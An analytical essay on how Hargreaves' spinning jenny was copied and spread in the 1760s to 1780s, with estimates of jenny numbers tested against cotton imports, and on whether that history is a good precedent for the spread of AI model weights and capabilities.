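# The copying of Hargreaves' spinning jenny as a precedent for the spread of AI capabilities

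## The spinning jenny, AI model weights and the comparison between them

The spinning jenny is a hand-driven machine on which one person spins many threads at once. James Hargreaves, a weaver living near Blackburn in Lancashire, built the first one in the mid-1760s, and within about twenty years other people had built thousands more. People wondering how quickly a new AI capability will spread from the company that first develops it to everyone else might look to the jenny as a precedent. Whether it is a good guide depends on how copying the jenny's wooden frame compares with copying an AI model's weights, which are a very large file of numbers.

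### Spinning by hand

Cotton fibres are short, and spinning turns a tangle of them into one continuous thread. Every method of spinning draws the fibres out into a line of the right thinness and twists them so that they grip one another and the line holds together.

Workers in Lancashire cottages spun cotton in three stages, according to Baines's *History of the Cotton Manufacture in Great Britain* (1835). First, a worker carded the cotton, combing it between two hand cards (boards set with wire teeth) until the fibres lay roughly parallel, and then stripped it off in a loose roll a few inches long. Next, the spinner fed these rolls one after another to the spindle of a wheel, turning the wheel with one hand and pulling the cotton away with the other. This stage, called roving, produced a soft, barely twisted strand about as thick as a candle-wick, also called a roving. Finally, she spun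 the roving in the same way, drawing it much finer and twisting it much harder.

The spindle is a thin rotating rod. If the spinner holds the thread nearly in line with the rod, each turn slips off the tip and adds a twist, and if she holds it at a right angle, each turn winds the thread onto the rod. So she drew and twisted a length, changed the angle, wound it on, and began again. Because one hand stayed on the wheel and the other controlled the thread, she could spin only one thread at a time. By Baines's account, thousands of these wheels, turning from morning till night, could not keep up with the weavers.

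### How the jenny works

Baines repeats a story that Hargreaves saw a one-thread wheel knocked over on the floor, still turning, with its spindle now pointing upwards. Whether or not the story is true, it illustrates the idea behind the jenny, which was to stand several spindles upright in a row and drive them all from one wheel. A spinner can't draw out eight threads at once with their fingers, so Hargreaves used a clasp instead, made of two horizontal wooden bars that open and shut like a parallel ruler and grip every roving at once. The clasp travels along the frame as a carriage, towards and away from the spindles.

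One cycle goes like this:

1. With the clasp open, the spinner lets a set length of roving run out between the clasp and the spindles.
2. She shuts the clasp, which now holds all the rovings fast.
3. With her left hand she draws the carriage away from the spindles, while her right hand turns the wheel and so spins all of them. The rovings stretch and twist together, and become yarn.
4. With her toe she lifts a piece of wood, which lets down a presser wire across the whole row of threads. The wire pushes them down from the spindle tips, so that they wind on instead of twisting. She runs the carriage back as the yarn winds, and opens the clasp for the next length.

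Hargreaves' 1770 patent describes how the spinner's right hand, left hand and toe divide the work. The first jenny had eight spindles and the patented one sixteen. Machines with twenty or thirty soon followed, and Baines knew of jennies with a hundred and twenty. The spinning cycle is the same however many spindles there are, so a builder who understood a small jenny understood most of a large one.

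The jenny mechanised only one step in making cloth. Someone still had to card the cotton and prepare the rovings, the loose strands that the jenny spun into yarn, and a jenny with sixteen spindles used them up far faster than a wheel with one. Jenny yarn was soft and lightly twisted. It was suitable for weft, the threads a weaver passes across the cloth, but too weak for warp, the lengthwise threads that the loom holds under tension. Lancashire weavers used linen for their warps until Richard Arkwright's water frame, a roller machine that he patented in 1769, gave them a strong enough cotton thread.

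### What a model's weights are

The AI systems discussed here are mostly large language models, programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The program turns the incoming text into numbers, then multiplies and adds these with billions of other numbers, called weights, through many layers to arrive at a likely next piece of text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the weights capture what the model has learned, which is the most important point for copying.

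Developers set a model's weights by training it. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) describes two stages. In pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a body of text, often tens of terabytes in size, and the training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. This requires thousands of specialised chips and can take months. Habibi, citing a 2023 report, puts the cost for a leading model at tens of millions of dollars. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a much smaller set of examples, perhaps ten thousand to a hundred thousand, to make it good at a particular job such as answering questions. This costs a fraction as much as pre-training.

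People tend to talk about "the model" as one thing. For the question of copying it helps to keep four things apart.

| | What it is | What a person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The programs that train and run the model | Train or run a model, given the other ingredients |
| Training recipe | The data, and the procedure for learning from them | Train a similar model, after paying for the computing |
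| Weights | The numbers that come out of training | Run this model on suitable hardware, and fine-tune it |
| Outputs | The text that the model returns | Use the answers, or train another model on them (distillation) |

With ordinary open-source software, people want the published code. Habibi points out, however, that a language model's training code is neither its only nor its most critical component, and that practical use depends on the weights. A developer can publish the weights while keeping the training data and the full procedure private, so people who download the weights can use the model without being able to make one.

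A joiner who got a good look at a jenny learned how to build another, but still had to build it spindle by spindle. Someone who copies a file of model weights gets an exact duplicate at almost no cost, but learns little about how to train the next model. There is no reason to expect imitating a machine and duplicating a file to proceed at the same speed or to be stopped by the same obstacles.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. The developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, and customers send in text and get text back. Hargreaves ran a somewhat similar business after he moved to Nottingham, where he and a partner kept their jennies and sold the yarn they spun on them to hosiers.

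In Habibi's count of releases by leading developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had kept their models mainly closed, Meta had released more of its models publicly than the other large technology companies, and Google had published smaller models but not its largest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists later major open-weight releases from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba, and OpenAI's first since 2019.

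Writers disagree about what to call downloadable models. Many people, Meta included, call any downloadable model "open source". Discourse Magazine's *Tech Innovation Dies in Darkness* (2024) reserves that term for models whose developers also publish the code and the training data, while Lawfare uses "open-access" for the kind Meta releases. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) treat openness as a separate choice for each component. That seems right, and the table above shows why. Still, the weights matter most for the spread of a capability because they contain the ability itself.

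### The argument from the jenny

Put as an argument, the comparison runs roughly as follows:

1. A useful design, the jenny, became public.
2. The law did not protect it. Hargreaves had a patent from 1770, but he never managed to enforce it.
3. Copies multiplied fast. The usual figure is more than 20,000 machines, which is a lobbyist's estimate for 1788 and no count.
4. An AI capability is like the jenny in the respects that made all this happen.
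5. So an AI capability will spread likewise.

The first three premises are historical, and evidence can settle them or at least narrow them down. The fourth is usually unstated, though the argument depends almost entirely on it. Accepting it requires knowing why the jenny spread as it did and checking whether the same causes apply to model weights. If the jenny spread because any competent joiner could build one, that explanation applies poorly to a model that takes thousands of chips to train, but fairly well to one whose weights are free to download.

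The word "likewise" is also ambiguous. On a weak reading, it means only that useful knowledge eventually spreads. That may well be true, but the jenny adds little support for it, and policymakers can do little with it. On a strong reading, it means that AI capabilities will spread about as fast and as far as the jenny did. This would be worth knowing, but it requires premise 4 to hold in detail.

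Several writers have come close to this argument. Discourse Magazine's essay lists the jenny among the inventions that Britain tried to keep to itself by restricting exports of textile machinery from 1774 and forbidding the workers who built it to emigrate. It then describes how Samuel Slater and Francis Cabot Lowell carried British methods to the United States anyway, and concludes that valuable knowledge is very hard to keep inside a company or a country and that America should favour open models. Hyperdimensional's *diffusion confusion*, a newsletter essay from January 2025, also opens with the jenny and the water frame, but it is about the American restrictions on exporting AI chips. It reaches a much less definite conclusion, saying that the restrictions might turn out to be the Biden administration's wisest decision or its most disastrous one, and expresses doubt that either Britain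 then or America now had much choice.

Hyperdimensional also makes a distinction missing from the simple version of the argument: Britain could fairly easily keep machinery at home, but not the knowledge in people's heads. Model weights resemble both, because they do the work of a machine for users who need not understand them, and they spread as easily as an idea. One reader of the essay countered that Chinese dynasties kept silk-making secret for what the reader put at a thousand years. The objection is fair, because precedents chosen from technologies famous for spreading cannot show how often technologies spread.

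Habibi instead compares open AI development to the sharing of designs among ironmasters in Britain's Cleveland district, who freely exchanged improvements to their blast furnaces in the nineteenth century. The economic historian Robert Allen named this practice "collective invention", and builders of steam engines shared improvements in a similar way. Habibi sees the same reliance on trial and error in open AI development, but large technology companies now play the leading part, whereas the earlier sharers were often small firms. This is probably a better match than the jenny for a company that chooses to publish its weights, because Hargreaves kept his machine as secret as he could.

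None of these works uses the copying of the jenny inside England, or the failure of Hargreaves' patent, as a precedent for the spread of AI. The argument in that form has no particular author and has to be judged on the evidence.

### Two intervals

The speed at which an invention spreads depends on two intervals. The first runs from the first invention until other people can get hold of the design, and the second runs from then until wide use. The argument above does not distinguish between them.

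For the jenny, the first interval is short but hard to measure. An account from 1783 dated the first machine to about 1764, while Arkwright dated it to 1767. Baines thought that Hargreaves had started by 1764 but needed some years to get it right because he was poor and had to earn a living meanwhile. The end of the interval is also uncertain, because Hargreaves sold a few jennies before he left Lancashire in 1768 and patented the design in 1770. Depending on the dates chosen, the design took about one to six years to reach other people. The second interval, from then until thousands of jennies were at work, lasted most of the next two decades.

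In AI, the first interval is the time before others can run an equally capable model of their own, whether because someone released or stole the weights or a rival caught up. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts open-weight models several months behind the leading closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the gap at less than a year on prominent tests. Neither figure measures the second interval.

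There is good reason to think the second can be long. In *GPTs and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, an interview in which "GPT" stands for "general-purpose technology", the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that people looking at the Industrial Revolution focus on cotton because it grew so fast. He thinks Britain pulled ahead of its rivals because machine-making and mechanisation slowly spread through the whole economy. A podcast from the think tank ECIPE (2025) applies the same argument to AI, saying that technological leadership went to the country that spread such a technology most widely at home, which was not necessarily the one that led in inventing it. If Ding is right, the jenny was a fast part of a slow process, and anyone who uses its pace to forecast AI's effect on a whole economy will expect that effect too early.

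The first interval depends mostly on secrecy, patents, leaks and the skill of rivals. The second depends more on the cost of a copy and on its complements, the other things a user needs before the copy is useful, such as good rovings for a jenny or chips for a model. A government that keeps weights from leaking lengthens the first interval but may not affect the second. Restricting chips may slow down people who already have the weights.

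The intervals also need not come in order. While Hargreaves kept the jenny secret, it served one household, so the design had to spread before many people could spin with it. A closed model can serve millions of customers over the internet while its weights never leave the developer's machines. Wide use of such a model is therefore no sign that its design has spread. The number of users, the easiest figure to find for AI, measures something different from the number of jennies.

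## How the jenny's design got out, 1764 to 1770

At first the jenny was a family secret, and the way Lancashire merchants organised weaving made it easy to keep. Weavers in Oswaldtwistle, the township near Blackburn where Hargreaves lived, mainly produced Blackburn greys, a cloth of linen warp and cotton weft that merchants sent to London for printing. From about 1750 merchants gave a weaver ready-spun linen warp and raw cotton, and left him to get the cotton spun. Hargreaves probably worked on these terms. His wife and children could spin the weft on the jenny and he could weave it, so only the finished cloth had to leave the house.

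### The date of the first machine

The invention of the jenny is usually dated to 1764 or 1767. The best witness is Hargreaves' daughter Mary, who saw the events herself and in 1822, more than fifty years later, placed the invention in "the year 1766 or thereabouts". Chapman and Chassagne (1981), in *European Textile Printers in the Eighteenth Century*, also rely on Mary, but report her as dating it to 1764. They think it "surely more than a coincidence" that Robert Peel, the merchant who employed Hargreaves, started printing cotton cloth that same year, because printing raised the demand for yarn. If the jenny dates from 1766, the two events did not coincide, but two years of growing pressure on the spinners would explain the invention about as well.

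Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, accepts 1764 and, like Baines, attributes the later date to the years Hargreaves spent perfecting the machine. Daniels, in *The early English cotton industry* (1920), notes that the jenny did not become prominent before 1767. All of these dates could be roughly right if Hargreaves had the idea in 1764, had a machine that worked well by 1766, and had neighbours talking about it by 1767.

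A book published in 1823 credited the jenny to Thomas Highs of Leigh rather than to Hargreaves. Highs, who made reeds (the comb-like parts of looms), supposedly built a six-spindle jenny in 1763 or 1764 and named it after his daughter Jane. The evidence was mostly the recollections of two men, aged 69 and 75, about a machine they had seen as boys. Baines rejected the claim because Highs had testified at length about his inventions at a trial over Arkwright's patent and had never mentioned the jenny. That is a good argument but not quite conclusive, and Highs certainly built jennies later. If he built one before Hargreaves did, some of the early jennies in Lancashire may not have come from Hargreaves' design.

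### Robert Peel and the barn at Brookside

Robert Peel, grandfather of the future prime minister, was a farmer and cloth merchant nicknamed "Parsley" after one of his printed patterns. He knew that Hargreaves could build things because in about 1762 he had asked Hargreaves for help with a carding engine, a machine to do the work of hand cards.

In Mary's story, as Chapman and Chassagne tell it, Peel noticed that the Hargreaves household was producing more and better work, although Hargreaves had let several spinners go. He could guess from this that there was a machine, but he had to see it to learn how it worked. He pressed Hargreaves, who gave way and showed the jenny to Peel and a small group of Blackburn cloth dealers. Peel then insisted on making the invention public. He also offered Hargreaves and his sons jobs at his new printworks at Brookside, and within a year Hargreaves had twenty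 jennies in a converted barn.

Allen, who draws on a 1964 biography of Hargreaves by Chris Aspin and Stanley Chapman, describes a friendlier Peel, who was Hargreaves' "venture capitalist". In his account, Hargreaves lodged in the remote village of Ramsclough while he got the machine right, but word got out. Neighbours who feared that the machine would lower the rate merchants paid for spinning broke into the house and destroyed the jenny and much of the furniture. In 1768 Hargreaves moved to Brookside, where Peel paid for premises. A mob attacked those as well and wrecked the jennies.

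Chapman had a hand in both books, so they are hardly independent, yet one describes Peel as a patron and the other says he forced the secret into the open. They agree on the main point that a merchant with money and a use for yarn knew all about the jenny well before Hargreaves had any legal protection for it. Some of the details are doubtful. For example, Chapman and Chassagne say that Hargreaves kept Peel's books at Brookside, but Baines and Allen both call him illiterate.

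### The move to Nottingham

After the attack at Brookside, Hargreaves left for Nottingham, a centre of the stocking trade, where the hosiers needed cotton yarn. Baines says his first employer there was a Mr Shipley, while Chapman and Chassagne name the hosiers Rawson, Heath and Watson. Grace's Guide's *James Hargreaves* lists all four as the merchants who invited him, so the two accounts are probably compatible.

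Shipley wanted to go into cotton spinning, and Hargreaves secretly made some jennies for him in a house. Baines gives no reason for the secrecy. Hargreaves may have feared another mob as much as he feared rivals. Thomas James, a joiner, soon persuaded him to leave Shipley for a partnership. James borrowed money, mainly by mortgaging property, and the two men built a small mill. They were spinning there when Hargreaves took out his patent in 1770.

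Baines got this from people in Nottingham more than sixty years later. One was John James, the partner's son, then in his eighty-third year. He was about sixteen when Hargreaves arrived and remembered him well enough to describe his build and height. The other was Hargreaves' grandson, who could hardly have done more than pass on family stories. Baines is therefore a fairly good source for Nottingham but a weak one for Lancashire. He describes only one attack, on the house, and leaves out Peel's part in the jenny. Mary is the better witness to what happened in Lancashire, though her memory was nearly as old as James's.

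Baines is more reliable, however, on one event in Lancashire. He reports that Hargreaves sold some jennies before leaving the county, to buy clothes for his six or seven children. The sales came up again in Nottingham, when Hargreaves' attorney heard of them and dropped his patent actions. The son of Hargreaves' business partner was well placed to know about this. Allen also accepts that the sales happened.

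A local tradition describes them as much larger. According to Cottontown's *Hargreaves, James 001*, a page of Blackburn history, Hargreaves built a number of jennies between 1764 and 1767 and passed them all on privately to neighbouring manufacturers. The page also wrongly states that he never patented the machine, so it is weak evidence by itself, but it supports the same conclusion as Baines.

### Four ways out

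The design had at least four ways of reaching other people, and they differed in how much say Hargreaves had.

| Way out | What happened | Hargreaves' consent |
|---|---|---|
| A machine sold | Hargreaves sold a few jennies in Lancashire before he left | Needed for the sale, but not for anything the buyer did with the jenny afterwards |
| A backer with his own interest | Peel got a look at the jenny and then insisted on publicity | Given to Peel under pressure; after that Peel could talk to anyone |
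| A workman | The people who built and worked the Brookside jennies learned how they went together | Not needed once they had the job |
| A machine seen at work | Cloth dealers saw one, and a barn with twenty of them was hard to hide | Needed only while the jenny stayed behind his own door |

Hargreaves freely consented to very little of the spread of his design. He sold machines because he was poor, and he showed the jenny to the man who gave him work.

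Peel's interests also conflicted with Hargreaves'. A weaver with the only jenny in the district had an advantage over every other weaver. A merchant who bought cloth from many weavers gained little from one fast household but a great deal from a hundred, and he lost nothing if the others copied the machine. This is true whether Peel was a patron or a bully. Anyone rich enough to back Hargreaves probably wanted cheap yarn from as many people as possible.

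The workman is the hardest of the four to document. People must have helped build and run twenty jennies, but nobody recorded where they went after the mob's attack. In a better-known case from the same years, Arkwright's opponents claimed that he got the idea for his water frame by hiring John Kay, a clockmaker who had built a roller machine for Highs. They wanted to discredit Arkwright, but their claim shows that contemporaries thought a craftsman could carry a machine's design in his head to a new employer.

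By 1769 manufacturers at Bolton, Turton and Bury, all south of Blackburn, owned jennies, and one of them had five on his premises. Samuel Crompton, who lived near Bolton, learned to spin on a jenny that year. A decade later he invented the mule, which displaced it. This is evidence that people owned jennies, but it only suggests that they copied them. Hargreaves had made Crompton's jenny himself, so it had presumably reached Bolton through a sale, as some of the others may have. But Hargreaves was a poor weaver who had sold "a few" machines, and he is unlikely to have supplied manufacturers in three towns on his own. After 1770 he found enough manufacturers using jennies in Lancashire to threaten several with legal action.

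If Mary's date is right, the jenny spread from one cottage to manufacturers in three other towns in about three years. If the jenny dates from 1764, it took five. Either way, this happened before the patent, so the design can't have got out through the description Hargreaves filed in 1770.

### Why a look was nearly enough

Several inventors had been trying for years to build a machine on which one person could spin several threads at once. In 1761 the Society of Arts, a London body that gave prizes for useful inventions, advertised a reward for one that could spin six. It paid out for a six-thread machine in 1763, according to Daniels, but none of the entries seems to have been completely satisfactory. Other machines of the 1760s spared children the effort of turning a wheel but still needed one child's fingers to draw out each thread. Inventors knew what was wanted, but most lacked a mechanism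 to replace the fingers.

All of the jenny's parts, including the clasp, were in plain view. The patented version had sixteen spindles, measured about four feet each way and was mostly wood, with no sealed parts and no secret material. It made the same movements as a spinner at her wheel, so anyone who had grown up in a Lancashire spinning household would have recognised each step and seen which part of the machine performed it.

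Allen argues that the idea for the jenny was no great leap and that the hard part was getting it to work. Hargreaves spent years finding the right dimensions, linkages and sequence of movements, and adding the presser wire. All of this was visible in a finished jenny, so a joiner with a rule could copy down the design in an afternoon. John Holker, a Lancashire man who had become an inspector of industry for the French government, described jennies in 1773 as "altogether simple and easy to build".

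Hearing about the machine was much less useful. A French official had brought the jenny to France in 1771, and Imbert de St Paul, the government's inspector of manufactures at Nîmes, had heard of it but first saw one at work in February 1777. He wrote that it was very ingenious but very simple, and that he and his companions were "simply astonished we had failed to guess its secret". He was experienced and knew what the machine did, but he had not worked out how it did it. Most good mechanisms look obvious once explained, so his astonishment may exaggerate how close he had come. His failure still suggests that secrecy could have protected the jenny for some time if nobody outside the family had seen it.

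Chapman and Chassagne repeat a story about a deliberate attempt to copy Crompton's mule. Crompton had agreed to reveal the machine to manufacturers who paid into a subscription. Peel's son came to see it and pay his guinea, and supposedly brought several mechanics, who studied the details and took them back to the family's workshops. The mule was more complicated than the jenny, so if trained men could copy it after a visit, an ordinary joiner could probably copy a jenny the same way.

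Seeing a jenny was nearly enough to copy it. A copyist still needed good rovings to feed the machine and some practice with it, but neither was hard to get in Lancashire.

### What the riots changed

The attacks did Hargreaves great harm, but there is little sign that they slowed the jenny's spread. The manufacturers at Bolton, Turton and Bury had jennies within about a year of the destruction at Brookside. Even if a mob burned twenty of the wooden frames, plenty of people now knew how to make more.

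Small jennies soon came into wide use around Oswaldtwistle, where Hargreaves invented the machine. Baines believed that the neighbourhood lost the benefit of the jenny as a punishment for driving Hargreaves out, but for the small jennies this seems to be wrong. The hostility later settled on the large machines in manufacturers' workshops. When crowds broke machinery around the Blackburn district in 1779, they left the small household jennies alone. Afterwards, Peel moved his spinning business to Burton in Staffordshire.

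So the riots probably affected where people spun, and what size of jenny they used, more than whether they used one. The 1768 riots also brought the jenny to Nottingham by driving Hargreaves there. Without them, he might have stayed at Brookside making jennies for Peel, and the Nottingham hosiers would have had to wait for someone else to bring them one. Nobody can say how fast the jenny would have spread if Lancashire had been quieter, but it might have been somewhat faster, since some people must have put off buying one for fear of having their windows broken.

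## How many jennies there were and how fast the number grew

Nobody ever counted the jennies. Many stood in weavers' cottages scattered across Lancashire and Cheshire, so any total was a guess. Three men wrote down estimates in the 1780s, but all three were taking part in political disputes about the cotton trade, and each had a reason to prefer a higher or lower figure.

### Colquhoun's 20,070

The usual figure of more than 20,000 jennies comes from *An Important Crisis, in the Callico and Muslin Manufactory in Great Britain* (1788), by the Scottish merchant and statistician Patrick Colquhoun. He put the number at 20,070. By his account, 15,000 spun weft for cloth whose cotton warps came from water frames. He described the other 5,070 as "spinning independently" but did not explain what they were used for. He put the average jenny at eighty spindles, which makes about 1.6 million spindles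 in all.

Colquhoun said he got these numbers from "a very accurate enquiry" made at Manchester on 6 March 1788. He was new to Lancashire, and an enquiry in one town on one day can't have covered many cottages. He was also a paid lobbyist for the makers of calico and muslin, who were in dispute with the East India Company over the cotton cloth it imported from India. Those imports would seem to threaten more workers if the industry looked larger.

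Baines called the pamphlet's estimates of the trade "preposterously exaggerated". According to the pamphlet, the value of the cotton manufacture rose more than thirty-sevenfold between 1767 and 1787, but the quantity of raw cotton used rose less than sevenfold. The pamphlet put the workforce at 350,000, whereas Baines calculated 162,000 from a government estimate and the growth in imports. He thought its list of 143 cotton mills was probably close to correct, however. Mills were large and conspicuous, so a newcomer could get a decent count by asking around in Manchester, but this would work much less well for jennies in back rooms.

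A popular version of the figure also has the wrong date. The history website Spartacus Educational gives over 20,000 jennies in use in Britain by the time Hargreaves died in 1778, but Colquhoun's estimate is for 1788. Someone may have misread the year. The error makes the jenny appear to have spread nearly twice as fast.

### Arkwright's 8,000

Richard Arkwright's estimate in 1784 was much lower, at 8,000 jennies. He reckoned that 5,333 belonged to "the lower class", one to a household, and that these families spun only the cotton they would weave themselves. The other 2,667 belonged to people who owned several or who spun for hire. He gave the household jennies up to thirty spindles and the others an average of seventy-four. The two counts are less exact than they look, since they are two-thirds and one-third of 8,000.

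Arkwright also had an interest, because he wanted the government to replace its new excise duties on cotton cloth with a tax on machinery. Other manufacturers complained that his tax would protect his lead in spinning warp. But he had little to gain from misstating the number of household jennies, because he accepted that their owners could afford only a small, one-time licence fee. If anything, he had reason to exaggerate the number of machines so that the government would expect more from the tax, and his total is still the lower of the two.

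He was probably also the better judge. He had known the Lancashire trade for many years, and he distinguished the small jennies in cottages from the large ones in workshops. Colquhoun's average of eighty spindles is too high for cottages, where many of his 15,000 weft jennies must have stood. A jenny with fifty or sixty spindles was at least thirteen feet wide, and the house where Hargreaves is said to have invented the machine measured about eighteen feet by nineteen.

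The third estimate, from Ralph Mather's *An Impartial Representation of the Case of the Poor Cotton Spinners in Lancashire* (1780), covers only the larger jennies, those with more than twenty-four spindles. Mather put their number at 3,000, including similar hand machines for doubling, twisting and roving. This is fairly close to Arkwright's 2,667, but the comparison is rough because the two men drew the line between large and small differently, and Mather, who was pleading for the poor spinners, had reason to make the large machines look numerous.

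Maw, Solar and colleagues (2022) compare the contemporary estimates in *After the great inventions* and note that Arkwright's covers England while Colquhoun's covers Britain. Scottish jennies may therefore account for some of the gap. They regard Arkwright as well informed about water frames but more speculative about jennies, since he thought most of them were in people's homes. Even his lower total is several times the roughly 1,200 jennies that a writer in 1781 said France had.

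### Checking the estimates against the cotton

Historians can roughly test both estimates against customs records of raw cotton imports, because they can estimate how fast a working spindle used cotton.

Maw and colleagues reckon that a jenny spindle in the 1790s spun about 1.2 hanks a day, a hank being 840 yards, of a coarse yarn with sixteen hanks to the pound. That is 0.075 lb of cotton a day, or 22.5 lb in a year of 300 working days. Applying this rate to both estimates gives the following:

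- Colquhoun's 1.6 million spindles would have used about 36 million lb a year. In Baines's customs figures, the whole country imported only 23 million lb in 1787.
- Arkwright's jennies would have had about 357,000 spindles, if every household jenny had the full thirty, and would have used about 8 million lb a year. The country imported 11.5 million lb in 1784.

So Arkwright's estimate fits the cotton supply and Colquhoun's doesn't come close. But Colquhoun's spindle count is much further off than his jenny count. Candle-wicks took about 1.5 million lb of the cotton imported in 1787, and the number of water frames Colquhoun counted would have used about 7 million lb. The rest could have supplied roughly 650,000 jenny spindles. That is about thirty-two spindles for each of his 20,070 jennies, which is not absurd. If the average jenny had about forty-five spindles, as Arkwright's figures imply,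 there was enough cotton for some 14,500 jennies.

These estimates are rough. Families surely did not work their jennies 300 days a year, and fine yarn uses less cotton than coarse, so there could have been more jennies than this. There could also have been fewer, because some cotton was wasted. A rise from 8,000 jennies in 1784 to 20,000 in 1788 is more plausible than usually thought, even though the mule was spreading quickly, because cotton imports doubled between 1784 and 1787 and Colquhoun himself put the number of mules in 1788 at only 550. Arkwright's 8,000 is probably about right for 1784. For 1788, 10,000 to 15,000 seems more likely than 20,000, though 20,000 small jennies would not have been impossible.

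The cotton figures are also evidence against the popular claim that there were 20,000 jennies by 1778. Maw and colleagues estimate that a sixteen-spindle jenny in the 1770s spun 1.6 lb of cotton a day. Working full time, 20,000 of them would have needed 9.6 million lb a year, but imports averaged only 6.8 million lb a year from 1776 to 1780.

### The doubling time

A doubling time makes it easier to compare the jenny's growth with the growth of other things. It is the time between two counts divided by the number of times the first must double to reach the second. Starting from one machine, thirteen doublings make 8,192, which is close to Arkwright's figure of 8,000. If Hargreaves built the first jenny in 1766, the thirteen doublings took eighteen years, or about seventeen months each.

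| From | To | Doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 jenny in 1766 | 8,000 in 1784 | 13.0 | 17 months |
| 1 jenny in 1766 | 20,070 in 1788 | 14.3 | 18 months |
| 20 jennies in 1768 | 8,000 in 1784 | 8.6 | 22 months |
| 8,000 jennies in 1784 | 20,070 in 1788 | 1.3 | 3 years |

The top two rows agree closely, but this is not evidence that either estimate is right. Over so many doublings, a large error in the final count hardly changes the average doubling time. If Arkwright missed half the jennies in England and there were really 16,000, the doubling time would fall by only about a month.

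The choice of starting point affects the doubling time more. The first four of the thirteen doublings took the count from one jenny to sixteen, when Hargreaves and a few helpers were building the wooden frames themselves. The third row of the table starts from the twenty jennies in the barn at Brookside, which lengthens the doubling time to twenty-two months. Moving the invention back to 1764 adds only about two months to the figure in the top row.

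Growth also clearly wasn't steady, which an average can't show. The number of jennies first rose from one to twenty in about two years, doubling in less than six months. If both of the later estimates are correct, doubling took three years by the mid-1780s. A slowdown is to be expected once most of the households that wanted a jenny had one. A forecaster in 1784 who projected the average rate since 1766 forward would have predicted nearly 60,000 jennies by 1788, about three times even Colquhoun's figure.

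The amount of cotton spun grew far more slowly than the number of jennies. Cotton imports averaged 4.8 million lb a year in the early 1770s and reached 11.5 million in 1784, doubling about every nine years. Most of the early jennies must have replaced spinning wheels, so they added much less yarn than they spun. When a new machine takes over existing work, its numbers start from zero and grow very quickly for a while, even if the work itself is growing slowly.

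The evidence supports only a rough account of the jenny's spread. It was first used in one household, and less than twenty years later there were several thousand jennies, of which Hargreaves had sold at most a few.

### From eight spindles to a hundred and twenty

The jennies of the 1780s were often much larger than Hargreaves' eight-spindle original, so a count of jennies includes machines of quite different sizes. James Ogden, in *A Description of Manchester* (1783), recalled that country people had thought twelve spindles "a great affair at first". He also wrote that the awkward posture required by the early jennies put adults off, but that children of nine to twelve managed them easily.

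Later builders replaced the jenny's horizontal driving wheel with a vertical one, which was more comfortable for an adult, and drove the spindles from a long roller instead of running a separate cord to each. These changes made the jenny more complicated and expensive, but let builders make it much wider. By the early 1780s, jennies with eighty or more spindles were coming into use in workshops. One person could work a jenny of that size, and the operator was often a man.

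Maw and colleagues traced how jennies grew in size using 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery, mostly second-hand, from 1780 to 1835. A few jennies already had more than 100 spindles in 1780. By the late 1780s the standard was 84, and from the mid-1790s the most common sizes were 120 and 126. The largest, also from the mid-1790s, had 160. These figures don't show what size of jenny people had at home, because a small household jenny cost too little to be worth advertising.

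Counting spindles instead of machines doesn't solve the problem, because each spindle did less work on a jenny than on a wheel. Maw and colleagues estimate that a woman spun about eight hanks a day on a wheel, which had one spindle. A jenny with sixteen spindles, the number on Hargreaves' patented machine, spun about twenty-six hanks, or as much as three wheels, because the threads broke more often and the spinner had to stop to mend them. By the 1790s a jenny with ninety-three spindles, about the average in the advertisements, spun 112 hanks a day. It had nearly six times as many spindles as the patented machine but spun a little over four times as much.

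The number of jennies understates how much jenny spinning grew, while the number of spindles overstates it. Spindles doubled about every fourteen months, from eight in 1766 to the 357,000 implied by Arkwright's figures, while jennies doubled about every seventeen months.

### The riots of 1779

The American War of Independence brought a slump in the cotton trade, and in the autumn of 1779 crowds of Lancashire cotton workers went through the country around Blackburn breaking carding engines, water frames and large jennies. They spared jennies with up to twenty-four spindles. Baines had heard that the limit was twenty, and that the rioters sometimes cut a larger jenny down to the size they allowed instead of destroying it.

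This distinction made sense to them. Many had small jennies at home and had earned well from them. A Lancashire magistrate wrote in 1780 that a good spinner had for some years been able to earn as much as a weaver or more, whereas a wife with a single spindle had previously earned comparatively little. Manufacturers owned the large jennies, and the household spinners feared that those machines would take their work.

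According to Baines, many people in the middle and upper classes dreaded the machines and did what they could to protect rioters from punishment. They expected to pay higher poor rates to support workers who lost their jobs. At Birkacre, near Chorley, a mob destroyed a large mill that Arkwright had built. A strong force of police and soldiers was there but did not step in, because no magistrate asked them to.

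Ogden credits Dorning Rasbotham, a magistrate who lived near Bolton, with persuading the weavers in a printed address that jennies were good for them. People then accepted jennies "to a certain number of spindles", Ogden writes, but owners soon had machines three or four times that size. Arkwright's figures suggest that the rioters had been right to worry, because by 1784 the larger jennies had at least 55 per cent of the spindles, though they were only a third of all jennies. If the average household jenny had sixteen spindles, as Maw and colleagues assume, the larger jennies' share was about 70 per cent.

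### How the jenny disappeared

Household jennies were the first to disappear, and the best evidence of their disappearance comes from criminal court records. It was a specific offence for weavers who worked at home to keep or sell material that a manufacturer had given them, and the records of these cases mention the material. If it was raw cotton, the weaver's household was still spinning its own weft, by then usually on a jenny, whereas a household given ready-made weft had nothing to spin.

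Raw cotton appears in more than 80 per cent of these prosecutions in the 1770s and early 1780s, in less than 5 per cent by the start of the nineteenth century, and in none after 1804. There are few cases from the 1770s, prosecutions are an indirect measure of how people worked, and raw cotton may have been easier to steal unnoticed than finished yarn. But the fall is too large for these problems to explain. Household jennies seem to have become common and then mostly vanished within about forty years of the jenny's invention.

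Workshop jennies lasted somewhat longer, until Crompton's mule replaced them. The mule could spin both warp and weft, and its yarn was finer and more even. In the advertisements that Maw and colleagues collected, jennies appear in about 80 per cent of notices in the early 1780s, fewer than half by the mid-1790s and about a fifth by 1800. Mules first appear in 1788 and become more common than jennies around 1795. Most of the machines for sale had probably been in use for three to five years, so the mule had most likely become the more common choice by the early 1790s.

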